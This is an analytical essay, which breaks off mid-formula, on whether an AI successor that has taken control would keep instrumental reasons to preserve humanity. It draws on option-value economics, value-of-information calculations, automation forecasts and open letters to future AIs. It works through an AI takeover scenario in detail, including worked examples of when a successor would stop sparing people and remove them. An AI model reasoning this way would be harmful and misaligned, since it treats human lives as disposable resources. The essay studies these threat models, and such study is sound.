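# Would an AI successor's instrumental reasons to preserve humanity expire?

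## What does it mean for a reason to preserve humanity to expire?

A *successor* is an AI system, or a society of them, that has overtaken humanity in capability and decides what happens on Earth. Even a successor that was indifferent to people could endanger them, because it might put the land and energy they use, and the matter they are made of, to other uses. Several writers have argued that it would still keep people alive because they would be useful to it. They could run its machines, catch its mistakes, supply information, or stand in reserve in case it broke down. Some add that the successor could never be certain that nobody was watching how it treated people.

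Most of these reasons depend on something the successor does not yet know or cannot yet do. It would keep learning and building, presumably faster than people can, so how long each reason would last matters a great deal.

### Useful, or valued for its own sake

An *instrumental reason* for keeping something is that it serves some other goal. A *final value* is something an agent wants for its own sake. A household might keep a diesel generator only because the mains supply is unreliable and the family wants to keep the freezer and lights running. A neighbour who loves restoring old engines may value the same model for its own sake, so improvements to the power grid would give him no reason to part with it.

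Discussions of AI usually apply the distinction to the machine's own survival. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) discusses a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal-directed system would try to become more efficient, keep its goals unchanged, gain resources and avoid shutdown. A chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay switched on only until the game ends. An instrumental reason to keep humans alive would likewise last only as long as their survival served the AI's goals.

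### Benefit against cost

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that a thing may have instrumental value to a system when its expected benefits exceed what the system gives up for it. *Expiry*, then, is the point from which the successor gives up more by keeping humans than it expects to gain from them.

In symbols, let $b_i(t)$ be the benefit that the successor expects at time $t$ from reason number $i$, and let $c(t)$ be the cost of keeping people, including the risk they pose. Keeping them pays as long as

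$$b_1(t) + b_2(t) + \dots + b_n(t) > c(t).$$

In *Message to Any Future AI*, an open letter to machines, Turchin (2021) makes nearly the same calculation. He counts satisfying the owners of a possible simulation, other practical uses of humans, and keeping tacit bargains with other agents as benefits of preserving humanity. Against these he sets the risks that people pose and the value of their atoms and habitat. For humanity to survive, he says, the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks "for any t", meaning at every point in time. He expects both to shrink as the AI grows and the benefits to stay larger, but he does not derive this. He guesses from the number and variety of humans' possible uses that they are worth about 1 per cent of all the resources available to an AI.

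A single reason can expire, in the sense that it would no longer justify preserving humanity on its own, while several weak reasons together still do, because their benefits add up. Turchin relies on this, offering around forty arguments in the hope that their sum is not negligible. But the sum is less durable when the reasons are not independent, because one change can remove several of them. If a successor needs human electricians and chip-makers, for example, a self-sufficient robot industry would remove both needs at once.

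The benefits are also *expected* benefits, so they depend on what the successor believes. If it wrongly concluded that it could manage without people, it would treat the reason as expired, even if the machines stopped working a year later.

All this assumes an agent that weighs everything by a single value. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that a truly intelligent system would hold several competing values, each moderating the others. For such a successor, there may be no precise moment when preserving people stops being useful. But unless it values people for their own sake, having several values seems only to make the time of expiry less definite.

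### Three ways for a reason to end

A reason that rests on uncertainty expires once learning resolves the uncertainty. The family with the generator may keep it because they do not know whether the new substation will hold, but after a few winters they know. Similarly, a successor might keep people because it cannot tell whether they hold knowledge that it lacks, and stop once it can tell. Learning can also give a successor new reasons to keep people. Turchin suggests that a mature AI may find uses for them that a younger one would miss.

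A reason can expire when a better means becomes available. The family's generator still works as well as ever, but they buy a battery that does the same job for less. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes that an AI bent on acquiring resources will rationally choose the least-cost means. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) cite a precedent from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain's working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901, and by 1924 the internal combustion engine had cut them to fewer than two million. Clark observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have stayed in work, but that this wage no longer covered the cost of feed. Sotala and Yampolskiy raise the same objection to the idea that AIs would keep humans for the gains from trade, because an AI with enough power could remove its human partners,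 create better ones and trade with those.

A reason to preserve humanity can expire because the danger behind it passes. Similarly, if the electricity company rebuilds the grid and the power cuts stop, a household no longer needs its backup generator, even if nobody has invented a better one. A successor might keep people as insurance against a breakdown that it could not repair, or treat them well in case an unseen observer would otherwise punish it. Turchin writes that benevolence an AI shows to an outside observer for practical reasons "will turn off as soon as the peer control disappears".

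The three happen on different timescales. Finding a better means is mostly an engineering problem, and one can at least try to estimate when a robot could do an electrician's work. How long learning takes depends on the question, and some questions may have no final answer. A danger can pass without the successor being able to confirm it, in which case the successor still has a reason to preserve humanity after the danger is gone.

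### Why the timing matters

Because extinction is irreversible, a successor that destroys humanity too soon may lose something for good, while one that keeps people too long only wastes some upkeep. Turchin bases an argument for delay on this asymmetry. An AI that spares humanity can still change its mind, so he advises it to put off every irreversible act until it has finished improving itself or has a complete model of the universe, whichever comes first. The advice expires at that point because it rests on *option value*, the worth of not yet doing something irreversible while one may still learn more.

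The irreversibility of extinction gives an AI successor a reason to wait before destroying humanity, but that reason could expire. Turchin asks an AI that insists on killing people to do it reversibly, by freezing their brains or at least scanning them. A successor confident that it could rebuild humanity from those brains or scans would have much less reason to wait.

Humanity is safe only if the successor's instrumental reasons to preserve it outweigh the reasons against at every moment. A single lapse can end humanity if the successor acts on it, however useful humans were before.

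An AI can lose its reason to preserve humanity without gaining a reason to destroy it. A family with a reliable grid may leave the generator in the shed for decades because hauling it away costs money. Turchin similarly argues that an AI that no longer needs people may find that killing them takes more effort than their atoms are worth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that an idealised incentive does not show that a trained system will act on it, let alone succeed. The same is true of an incentive to keep humans. But humanity could also be lost without anyone setting out to destroy it, much as horses declined when people stopped paying for their feed. What happens to humanity after the reason expires depends largely on how few resources its survival takes.

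### The lists and the letters

The reasons come from a small and rather odd literature. In 2012 Kaj Sotala was preparing a survey, later published with Roman Yampolskiy, and had planned a heading called "They Will Need Us" for the claim that AI is no great risk because it will always need something humans have. He had found two sources, one of them Samuel Butler, who argued in 1863 that machines would need people to help them reproduce. Sotala was sure he had heard the claim more often than that, so he asked the readers of an online forum for examples. He wanted arguments that destroying humans would lose something irreplaceable, not the general case for trade. The replies were mostly sceptical, though one respondent passed on a remark by the novelist Vernor Vinge that people might serve the machines as a kind of backup.

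Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey groups the arguments for doing nothing about AI risk under three headings: AI is too distant, the risk is small, or human extinction would not matter. It has no separate heading for AI's dependence on humans. In their closest discussion of that dependence, they conclude that AIs might have no reason to keep people around once people had negligible power.

The letters take the opposite side and address the machine directly. Turchin credits earlier attempts, including a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson to make a rogue AI doubt whether its world was real, and a book preface from the same year in which J. Storrs Hall urged future AIs to keep the consciences that people had given them. His own contribution was to collect every argument he could find. He entered an earlier version of the letter, *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2017), for a prize in AI alignment,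 the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. A reader objected that an AI should discount arguments from somebody with so much at stake in the conclusion. Turchin answered that some of the arguments, such as offers of a deal, do not depend on the motives of the person who makes them. He puts the chance that such a message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1 per cent.

Turchin addresses his letter to a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. He considers this the most dangerous kind, because it understands little, faces rivals, and has reason to fear that people will switch it off. It also still depends on people, because if it killed everyone, the power stations would stop and so would its computers. Turchin argues that by the time it could do without human industry, it would be beyond the reach of human weapons and have no need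 to kill in self-defence. A mature AI with the resources of many star systems would have still less to gain from the Earth.

On Turchin's account, an AI's motives for killing people fade as it ages. That is plausible, but several of its motives for keeping them fade too, and the need for human labour ends just when he says humans stop being a threat. A successor that has only just taken control may still be a Young AI in his sense, but it will not remain one, so any reason to preserve humanity that applies only to a Young AI will expire.

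In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller published *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. Chakrabarti (2025) revised and extended it as an *Epistle to the Successor*, leaving some sections unchanged. He uses "Successor" only for human-made intelligences that would seek to replace humans, and he counts enslaving them or ruining their environment as replacement. His arguments for preserving humanity include option value, respect for property, the chance of a hidden trap or a simulated test, and how aliens or the successor's own creations might view its treatment of humanity. He accepts that the successor may come to supersede its makers and seeks only "a deferral (perhaps for hundreds of human years)".

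Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. They think people who look for reasons an AI would preserve humanity start with an outcome they like and then invent stories about why an AI would want it. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* (2025), they write that happy, healthy, free people "aren't the most efficient solution to almost any problem". They point to chess, where a human with an AI now plays worse than the AI alone, and to medicine, where doctors with an AI's help often diagnose worse than the AI alone. Even if a successor wanted a diversity of opinion, it could design minds that were more varied than humans and needed fewer resources to run.

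This is the better-means argument in its most general form. It is hard to answer when applied to human labour, but it has limits. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humans would have to be the *best* way for the AI to get something it wants, which is stricter than the cost-benefit condition. Humans already exist, while their replacements have to be designed and built, so humans can be worth keeping until the better option is ready. The argument therefore gives grounds to expect that the reason to preserve them will expire, but not to predict when. The argument is also weaker where the successor's treatment of humans is itself what matters. If a hidden tester wants to see whether the successor spares humanity, building a substitute mind will not pass the test, so the sceptic has to argue instead that such a tester is improbable or does not care whether humanity is spared.

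The table sorts the main reasons by what each depends on and what would end it.

| Reason to keep humans | What it depends on | What would end it | Way of ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | The successor's machines still need human hands, power or goods | An industry that runs, repairs and reproduces itself without people | Better means |
| Backup | Some fault could disable the successor's systems but leave people able to restart them | Reserve machines that would survive the same fault, or the end of any such fault | Better means, or the danger passes |
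| Error check | People notice mistakes that the successor's own checks miss | Artificial checkers that catch the same mistakes, or proof that none remain to catch | Better means, or learning |
| Information | Living people hold something useful that records and models lack | The successor has learned, or can reconstruct, everything it has a use for | Learning |
| Possible testers | The successor cannot rule out an observer who cares how it treats people | Convincing evidence that nobody is testing it, or the end of the test | Learning, or the danger passes |
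| Promises and precedent | Other powerful agents will judge the successor by how it treats people | No agent remains whose trust or restraint it needs | The danger passes |

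## How does the value of waiting change as a successor learns?

One argument for sparing humanity depends entirely on what an AI might later learn. In their 2023 appeal, Miller and colleagues tell the machine that humans may prove useful in ways it has not yet thought of. An AI that plans to turn planet-sized masses into computing power must expect to know far more later, so, like Turchin, they advise it to wait. *Epistle to the Successor* extends the argument from humans to advanced biological life on Earth. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI might kill everyone and later bring humanity back. They ask whether it can be sure that this would take fewer resources than keeping people alive in the meantime, and they request a few centuries in which people could build machines to search for ways of being useful.

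A critic who answered the appeal on the machines' behalf noted that it contains no calculation of either cost, and that sustaining nearly eight billion people takes a lot of resources. The critic argued that a few thousand people would be enough as a hedge against some later discovery, just as conserving three-toed sloths does not require a billion of them.

Another reader replied in the role of a squiggle maximiser, a stock example of an AI that wants only to fill the world with some worthless shape. Such an AI would probably keep humans in some form until it knew they were no help, because keeping them would take comparatively few resources. But it would make working out its strategy a top priority, and it could eventually think of everything. Its early uncertainty would therefore not protect people for long unless they were useful for some more concrete reason.

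Both critics accept that a successor would have some reason to wait, but they doubt that the reason covers many people or lasts very long. We can test the doubt about how long it lasts with a little arithmetic.

### Option value in environmental economics

The theory comes from disputes over land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) examined choices such as whether to build a ring road through the public forests around Paris. A planner who fells a forest cannot get it back, and may later learn what it was worth. According to the OECD, option value arises only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

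Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest model. A planner chooses whether to preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods, and development is permanent. To apply the model to a successor, let $d=0$ mean that it keeps humans and $d=1$ that it removes them. The benefit is $B_1(d)$ in the first period and $B_2(d,\theta)$ in the second, where $\theta$ stands for whatever the successor does not yet know but will learn when the second period begins. If it waits, it expects

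$$B_1(0) + E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big],$$

because it can choose the better course once it knows $\theta$. If it removes humans at once, it expects $B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$.

A careless planner would ignore the coming information and work with averages, which makes waiting look worth only $B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$. Option value is the amount by which this falls short:

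$$OV = E\big[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\, B_2(1,\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\, E[B_2(1,\theta)]\big\} \geq 0.$$

It cannot be negative, since a planner who learns the answer can still do whatever it would have done in ignorance.

Suppose the successor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that humans are useful. If they are, keeping them would be worth 1,000 in the second period, and otherwise nothing. Removing them would free resources worth 8 in each period, so immediate removal brings 16. If the successor waits and learns whether humans are useful before the second period, it has a 1 per cent chance of getting 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of getting 8. The expected value of waiting is 17.92, so it waits. Of that, 7.92 is option value, which comes from being able to remove humans later if they aren't useful. A successor that ignored this option would value waiting at only 10 and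 remove humanity immediately.

Option value does not always make waiting the better choice. If the resources were worth 100 in each period, option value would be slightly higher, at 9, but waiting would yield 109 while immediate removal would yield 200. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) quote Arrow and Fisher's point that the irreversibility of an action "does not mean that it should not be undertaken".

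Fisher and Hanemann also deny that option value is a separate benefit. It corrects a calculation that left out the prospect of learning, and a proper calculation already includes it. This matters for anyone who hopes that many weak reasons for keeping humans will add up. Humanity's option value consists of the uses that the successor might yet discover for people. A successor that reasons well would allow for those uses without a letter reminding it to, and adding option value on top would count them twice.

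Uncertainty alone does not justify waiting. Fisher points out that waiting has value only because the decision maker expects to learn something in the meantime. A successor that no longer expected to find out whether humans were useful could have no reason to keep them, even if it was still unsure.

### If extinction could be undone

Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, explain that the loss of a species differs from other losses because the genetic information needed to produce more animals is lost when the last viable pair dies. The death of one animal matters little to the species while others can breed. They compare extinction to losing every plan for building a useful machine, and add that option value also exists where restoration is possible but very slow or expensive.

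A successor with good enough records to rebuild humanity would be in that position. Miller and colleagues ask it to compare the resources needed to keep people with those needed to kill and then resurrect them. This overstates the case for keeping them, because the successor would resurrect people only if it found a use for them. If rebuilding humanity takes 100 units of resources and the chance of needing people is 1 per cent, rebuilding would take 1 unit on average. If keeping them takes 0.5 units a period, that justifies keeping them for two periods.

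The calculation assumes that rebuilt humans would serve as well as the originals. Fisher and Krutilla compare wilderness with paintings. A forgery that most museum visitors could not detect is still worth far less to a collector, and a replanted forest may likewise disappoint people who want the original. For most practical uses, a successor would not care about the difference. It might care if it wanted people as ambassadors to aliens who could tell survivors from replicas, a possibility Miller and colleagues raise.

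### How much is left to learn

The *value of information* is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before it decides. The most it could gain comes from learning the whole truth. If $U(a,\omega)$ is the worth of action $a$ when the true state of the world is $\omega$, and $q$ is the agent's present belief about $\omega$, then the value of perfect information is

$$VPI(q) = E_q\big[\max_a U(a,\omega)\big] - \max_a E_q\big[U(a,\omega)\big].$$

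The first term is what the agent expects if it can learn $\omega$ before acting, and the second is what it expects if it must act now. Option value in the two-period model has this form, with keeping and removing humans as the two actions.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call the same quantity the cost of uncertainty, and they show that no piece of evidence can raise it on average. The proof is short. Suppose the successor receives a free signal $s$ and updates its belief from $q$ to $q_s$. Before it sees the signal, its average expectation of $q_s$ is simply $q$, because an agent that already expected to change its mind in a particular direction ought to have done so. Then

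$$E_s\Big[E_{q_s}\big[\max_a U\big]\Big] = E_q\big[\max_a U\big], \qquad E_s\Big[\max_a E_{q_s}[U]\Big] \geq \max_a E_q[U].$$

The equality holds because averaging over the updated beliefs gives back the original one. The inequality holds because the successor could always ignore the signal and act as before. Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$E_s\big[VPI(q_s)\big] \leq VPI(q).$$

A successor should therefore expect each thing it learns to leave the value of further information no higher than before, and usually lower. A surprise can still raise that value in a particular case. In the second-period choice, the successor can remove humans for a sure gain of 100 or keep them for a 1 per cent chance of 1,000. Without further evidence, it would remove them. Perfect information would let it gain an extra 900 in one case out of a hundred, so the information is worth 9. If an unexpected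 finding raised the probability that humans are useful to 10 per cent, perfect information would be worth 90, and the successor would have far more reason to keep looking.

But such a finding can turn up at most one time in ten if the average belief is to stay at 1 per cent. In the other nine cases the probability drops to zero and there is nothing left to learn, so the average value of information is still 9. A finding that raised the probability to 50 per cent could turn up at most one time in fifty. Further information would then be worth only 50, because the successor would already lean heavily towards keeping humans, and the average would fall to 1. Information is worth most when the decision is closest, which in this example is at a probability of 10 per cent.

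The squiggle maximiser's forecast is therefore right on average, but the proof assumes that the successor's choices and stakes stay fixed. If the successor took up new projects in which humans might matter, information about humans could become more valuable even if it learned nothing surprising.

### When the search stops paying

The question is easiest when the successor can get information without using resources. Keeping humans in order to study them takes resources, and, as Fisher and Hanemann note, it makes no sense to use more resources to get information than the information is expected to be worth.

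Suppose again that there is a 1 per cent chance that humans are useful. If they are, each period of study has a 10 per cent chance of revealing it, and if they are not, study reveals nothing. The successor gains 1,000 from the discovery and loses 0.5 for each period it keeps humans. The first period of study brings an expected gain of $0.01 \times 0.10 \times 1{,}000 = 1$, twice the loss, so the successor keeps humans.

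If it finds nothing, it should think a little less of humanity's prospects, since an empty period is slightly more likely if there was nothing to find. Write $p_0$ for the initial probability and $\lambda$ for the chance of discovery per period if there is something to discover. After $n$ empty periods, Bayes' rule gives

$$p_n = \frac{p_0(1-\lambda)^n}{p_0(1-\lambda)^n + (1-p_0)}.$$

With a prize of $W$ and an upkeep of $c$, waiting another period is worthwhile as long as $\lambda\, p_n W > c$. The successor only needs to look one period ahead, because each empty period makes the next one less promising, so once a period isn't worth the upkeep, no later period will be.

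| Empty periods so far | Probability that humans are useful | Expected gain from one more period | Cost of one more period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.73% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.59% | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.53% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.48% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The successor stops waiting after seven periods, before it has established that humans are useless. It still gives them about a 1 in 208 chance of being useful, and if they were, seven periods would have had only a 52 per cent chance of revealing it. The squiggle maximiser promised to keep humans until it knew that they were no help, but a successor that weighs what it loses by waiting would stop well before then.

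If upkeep is a tenth as much, 0.05 a period, the successor carries on for 29 periods. At a hundredth it carries on for 51. While the probabilities are small, the number of periods is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{\ln(\lambda\, p_0 W / c)}{-\ln(1-\lambda)},$$

rounded up, so each tenfold saving adds about 22 periods. Cheaper upkeep lengthens the reprieve only logarithmically. This puts a figure on the critic's suggestion of keeping a few thousand people. Cutting the population from eight billion to eight thousand would make upkeep a million times cheaper, if the cost were proportional to numbers, and the reprieve would grow from seven periods to 138. That is about twenty times as long for a millionth of the price.

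A successor that could study humans ten times as quickly would have a shorter wait overall. Each period would take a tenth of the time and require a tenth of the upkeep. The successor would run 29 of these short periods instead of seven long ones, but together they would last only as long as 2.9 of the long ones.

All these numbers are invented, and the prize might not stay at 1,000. If it grew by at least a ninth each period relative to upkeep, the growth would offset the falling probability and the search would never stop. Fisher and Krutilla expect wilderness to become relatively more valuable in a similar way, because technical progress makes manufactured goods more plentiful but cannot produce wilderness. The parallel applies to humans only where the successor could not make a substitute. Even then, the successor would be spending resources on an ever smaller chance of an ever larger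 prize, and it is far from obvious that it would keep doing so.

### Learning by doing without people

The example assumes that the successor learns about humans by keeping them. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, because the information comes from research and does not require the irreversible step. They contrast it with cases where development itself supplies the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill to find out whether there is oil under the seabed, which strengthens the case for drilling at least some wells.

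A successor might be in the same position as the oil company. Whether its industry can manage without people may be hard to settle by reasoning, and the obvious experiment is to try. It could do this without killing anyone, by shutting people out of one factory or region and watching what happened. Fisher and Krutilla observe that a planner can divide land into parcels and develop them one at a time, whereas nobody can experiment on part of the atmosphere. Human labour seems more like land in this respect, at least where the factory or region being tested has no hidden dependence on people elsewhere.

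Delays can make such a trial misleading. Fisher and Krutilla's example is the refrigerator coolants that damage the ozone layer. Most of the gas escapes after someone scraps the refrigerator, and the skin cancers come later still, so by the time anyone sees the harm, much more is already on the way. A region without people might likewise run smoothly for years while a fault that only people would have noticed built up. A successor aware of this would need to run long trials and keep humans alive until the trials ended.

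### Facts to record and services that continue

The value of waiting after a successful search depends on what the successor has found. The literature on endangered species offers two examples. Solow and Polasky (1999) note that a species with no present use has a kind of option value because it may one day yield a medicine. Fisher and Krutilla describe a wild Mexican grass, related to maize, that grows back each year without replanting. By their highly conjectural estimate, a successful hybrid could save American farmers about $4 billion a year. In both cases, the species is valuable for the information it provides. Once chemists can make the drug, or breeders have the useful trait in a crop, the wild plant is no longer needed for that purpose.

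Other species are useful because they keep the soil fertile, regulate the supply of fresh water and break down waste, which even a complete description of them could not do.

A successor might discover a *recordable fact* about humans, such as an unusual molecule in their blood, and once it had the record it would no longer need the people. Or it might discover that humans provide a *continuing service*, which has value only while they are there to provide it. Humans who kept producing new and useful facts would also be providing a service, though whether they could keep doing so depends on what they have left to teach.

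In the stopping example, if the successor is searching for a fact it can record, its reason to keep humans ends whether the search succeeds or fails. It keeps them for at most seven periods, and a discovery in the second would let it dispose of them five periods sooner. If keeping humans took fewer resources, that would only extend the maximum wait.

If the successor is searching for a continuing service, and the 1,000 is the value of that service after subtracting upkeep, then finding it gives the successor a reason to keep humans after the search ends. The chance of finding it within seven periods is about 0.52 per cent. With upkeep a tenth as large, a search of 29 periods raises the chance to about 0.95 per cent. However long the search, the chance can never exceed 1 per cent, because that was the initial probability that humans were useful.

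Even a continuing service gives a reason to preserve its provider only until something else provides it more cheaply. Fisher and Krutilla give the example of nitrogen fertiliser, which can replace some of the work of nitrogen-fixing soil microbes. They judged that other ecosystem services had no substitute, and American farms already used a lot of fertiliser but still got considerably more nitrogen from natural systems than from fertiliser.

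## When would a successor no longer need people to run, repair or restart its machines?

Today's AI systems would soon stop without continuing human labour. AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, argues that an AI that killed everyone now would also be killing itself. Even if the power stations Turchin mentions kept running, the graphics processors AI runs on would last only five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the world's most complicated supply chains, and engineers carry much of the necessary knowledge in their heads.

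One reader objected that this argument never looks at the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways round parts of it. Stockpiling processors might be one. If a successor ran a tenth of its processors at a time and sealed up the rest, the same stock might last fifty to seventy years, provided the sealed ones did not decay and the power stayed on. The successor could then do without people before it could make everything for itself, as long as it was confident of learning how before its stocks ran out. That would still be a gamble, and a successor that could keep people a little longer would not need to take it.

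### What the machines would have to do

Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes a test for when the dependence ends. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. She calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if every human could drop dead and the AIs would keep making copies of themselves indefinitely. Her essay, which appeared in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes what that would involve if the AIs ran on hardware like today's. They would have to:

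- keep the power stations, the grid and the data centres in repair, and eventually replace them
- mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips
- build the robots that do all this, and mend them when they break
- find new sources of power and raw materials as the old ones run out
- protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, which can knock out power grids.

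Many of the jobs are small and scattered. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee mentions climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and squeezing through crawl spaces to connect them. A robot might do 99 per cent of a job and still need a person on site for the rest. If the successor needs a mineral from a particular mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine.

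Cotra guesses that today's AIs depend on tens of millions of people. That is roughly 1 per cent of humanity or less, so even now the need for labour is no reason to keep most people alive. She would like someone to map the whole system and track the number as it shrinks.

### Cognitive and physical work

In a later Planned Obsolescence essay, Cotra describes three stages in the automation of an industry. Machines reach *adequacy* when they can make some progress, however slow, without human help. They reach *parity* when removing the machines would slow the industry more than removing the people. They reach *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, because people are no longer worth the food and trouble they require.

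Once a successor's machines were adequate at producing more AI, it could survive the loss of humanity. But it would still lose output, perhaps nearly all of it, so it would have a reason to keep its human workers through the years between self-sufficiency and something close to supremacy.

Cotra applies the stages to AI research, which is mostly cognitive work, and to AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year.

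In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a post on measuring the pace of AI development that gives some evidence of how far AI has automated AI research. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. On Anthropic's scale, leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area the company measured.

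The 26 per cent is also Claude's own rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the post, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude then examined how people and AI had done them, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation.

Even if the 26 per cent figure is accurate, all the research could stop without people, because every project may contain a step that only a person can do. Cotra gives the example of farming, where tractors and harvesters have multiplied what a farm can grow, but the harvest would fall to zero if nobody drove them. An AI that can design an experiment may also lack a robot that can fit a cable.

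Progress in research could still let AIs take over the physical work sooner. Cotra expects it to produce AIs that learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chip-making, from far less data than today's systems need. The main remaining task would then be to build enough machines for them to control.

### How soon robots could do the rest

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI could arrive within five years and more likely than not will within ten. Lee puts the chance that it arrives within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

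They disagree partly about robots' bodies. Lee says robots can dance but have trouble picking something up without crushing it, because they lack the touch sensors and fine control of a human hand. He also worries about repair, since a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week can't replace a person who can work for thirty years and whose cuts heal. Progress has also been slower than he expected. Six years before the conversation, he wrote that delivery robots seemed about to spread everywhere. The robots worked, and the company behind them grew a lot, but they still aren't everywhere. Lee would allow ten to twenty years to get from a humanoid prototype that matches a person to the 100 million or more cheap, repairable robots he thinks would be needed.

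Cotra suspects that robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. She also sees a route that needs no humanoid robots, in which a superintelligent AI directs laboratory research and designs microscopic machines that copy themselves.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, agrees with her about the hardware in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which suggests that a machine with a competent controller can do skilled physical work. Binder used US government figures on what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work, including building more robots. He found that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years if he allowed for construction delays.

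The start would be slower, because the robots and automated factories do not exist yet. Binder thinks total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation would take four. But he expects robot production to grow from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Cotra thinks the machines now depend on about that many people.

His calculation assumes AI that can already do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, as a successor could from the start. Cotra and Lee count from today, so their forecasts include the time until such an AI exists. After a takeover, a successor could therefore need people for less time than either forecast suggests. It could still need them for fairly long if the takeover came early. Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society of workers through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could do everything.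 A successor that took power that way would need its workers for at least that long.

Binder argues that a few hard-to-automate tasks would not prolong the dependence by much. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of labour. If production doubled every one to two years, that would take four to nine years. People would then be extremely valuable to the successor, but it would also have a very strong incentive to automate the last tasks, and Binder thinks it would probably have done so by then.

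Lee's best counterargument is about *tacit knowledge*, skill that nobody has written down. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing while the machines and textbooks remain, and thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on that knowledge because it is profitable, or that the AIs will learn by trial and error. A successor could therefore lose the engineers with much less risk after working beside them for years than if it had only read the manuals.

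### Why being worse at everything isn't the end

A successor whose robots were better than people at every job might still gain from human work because of what economists call *comparative advantage*. A worker has a comparative advantage in a job if they give up less other work to do it than another worker would.

Suppose that in an hour a robot can carry out 20 inspections or make 10 parts, while a person can carry out 2 inspections or make a fifth of a part. The robot is better at both, but it is fifty times better at making parts and only ten times better at inspections. If the person inspects for an hour, the robot saves six minutes, in which it can make one more part. Suppose also that the land and energy needed to keep the person for each working hour could otherwise have made 0.4 parts. The successor then gains 0.6 parts per working hour by keeping the person.

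The table shows what happens as the robots improve, assuming that they use no more energy than before.

| Robots | Worth of a person's hour | What the same land and energy would otherwise make |
|---|---|---|
| As they start | 1 part | 0.4 parts |
| Ten times faster at both jobs | 1 part | 4 parts |
| Ten times faster at inspections only | 0.2 parts | 0.4 parts |
| Ten times faster at both, but with no chips for more robots | 1 part | Nothing |

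In the second row, the person still has a comparative advantage in inspections and an hour of their work is worth as much as before, but the successor would gain by giving their land and energy to robots. In the third row, the person's comparative advantage shifts to making parts, but they make only a fifth of a part an hour, half of what robots would make with the same land and energy. In the last row, the successor has no chips to build more robots, so it has no better use for the land and energy the person consumes.

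The last row is essentially the case made by the economics writer Noah Smith. His Noahpinion article *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better at everything, so long as something limits the amount of AI but does not limit people. That limit could be a shortage of computing power or a law restricting the energy and land that data centres may use. He does not claim that this is guaranteed. A shortage of energy would not protect people by itself, because they need energy too, and he accepts that AI might bid up its price until people couldn't afford food.

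Smith expects governments to step in before that happens, and he assumes that humans own the AI. Neither would hold under a successor, so only a physical shortage could keep people useful. Smith thinks such a shortage could persist, because the cost of a chip factory has been doubling every four years. At that rate it would take about thirteen years to rise tenfold. But Binder calculates that robots and chips would make up so little of an automated economy that even a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly slow its growth. If he is right, a chip shortage might keep people useful for some years during the build-out, but probably not for long afterwards.

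*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* (Am I Stronger Yet?), a direct reply to Smith, adds that people take time to manage and may waste the materials they work with. An AI could finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person. This problem grows as machines speed up. In the example, once the robots are ten times faster, an hour of a person's work saves only 36 seconds of a robot's time. If a robot spent longer than that giving instructions or checking the results, the successor would lose time by accepting the help, even if feeding the person took no resources.

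### When a wage no longer buys food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes the objection more general. Matthew Barnett writes the output of an economy as

$$Y = A\,L^a K^b W^c, \qquad a + b + c = 1,$$

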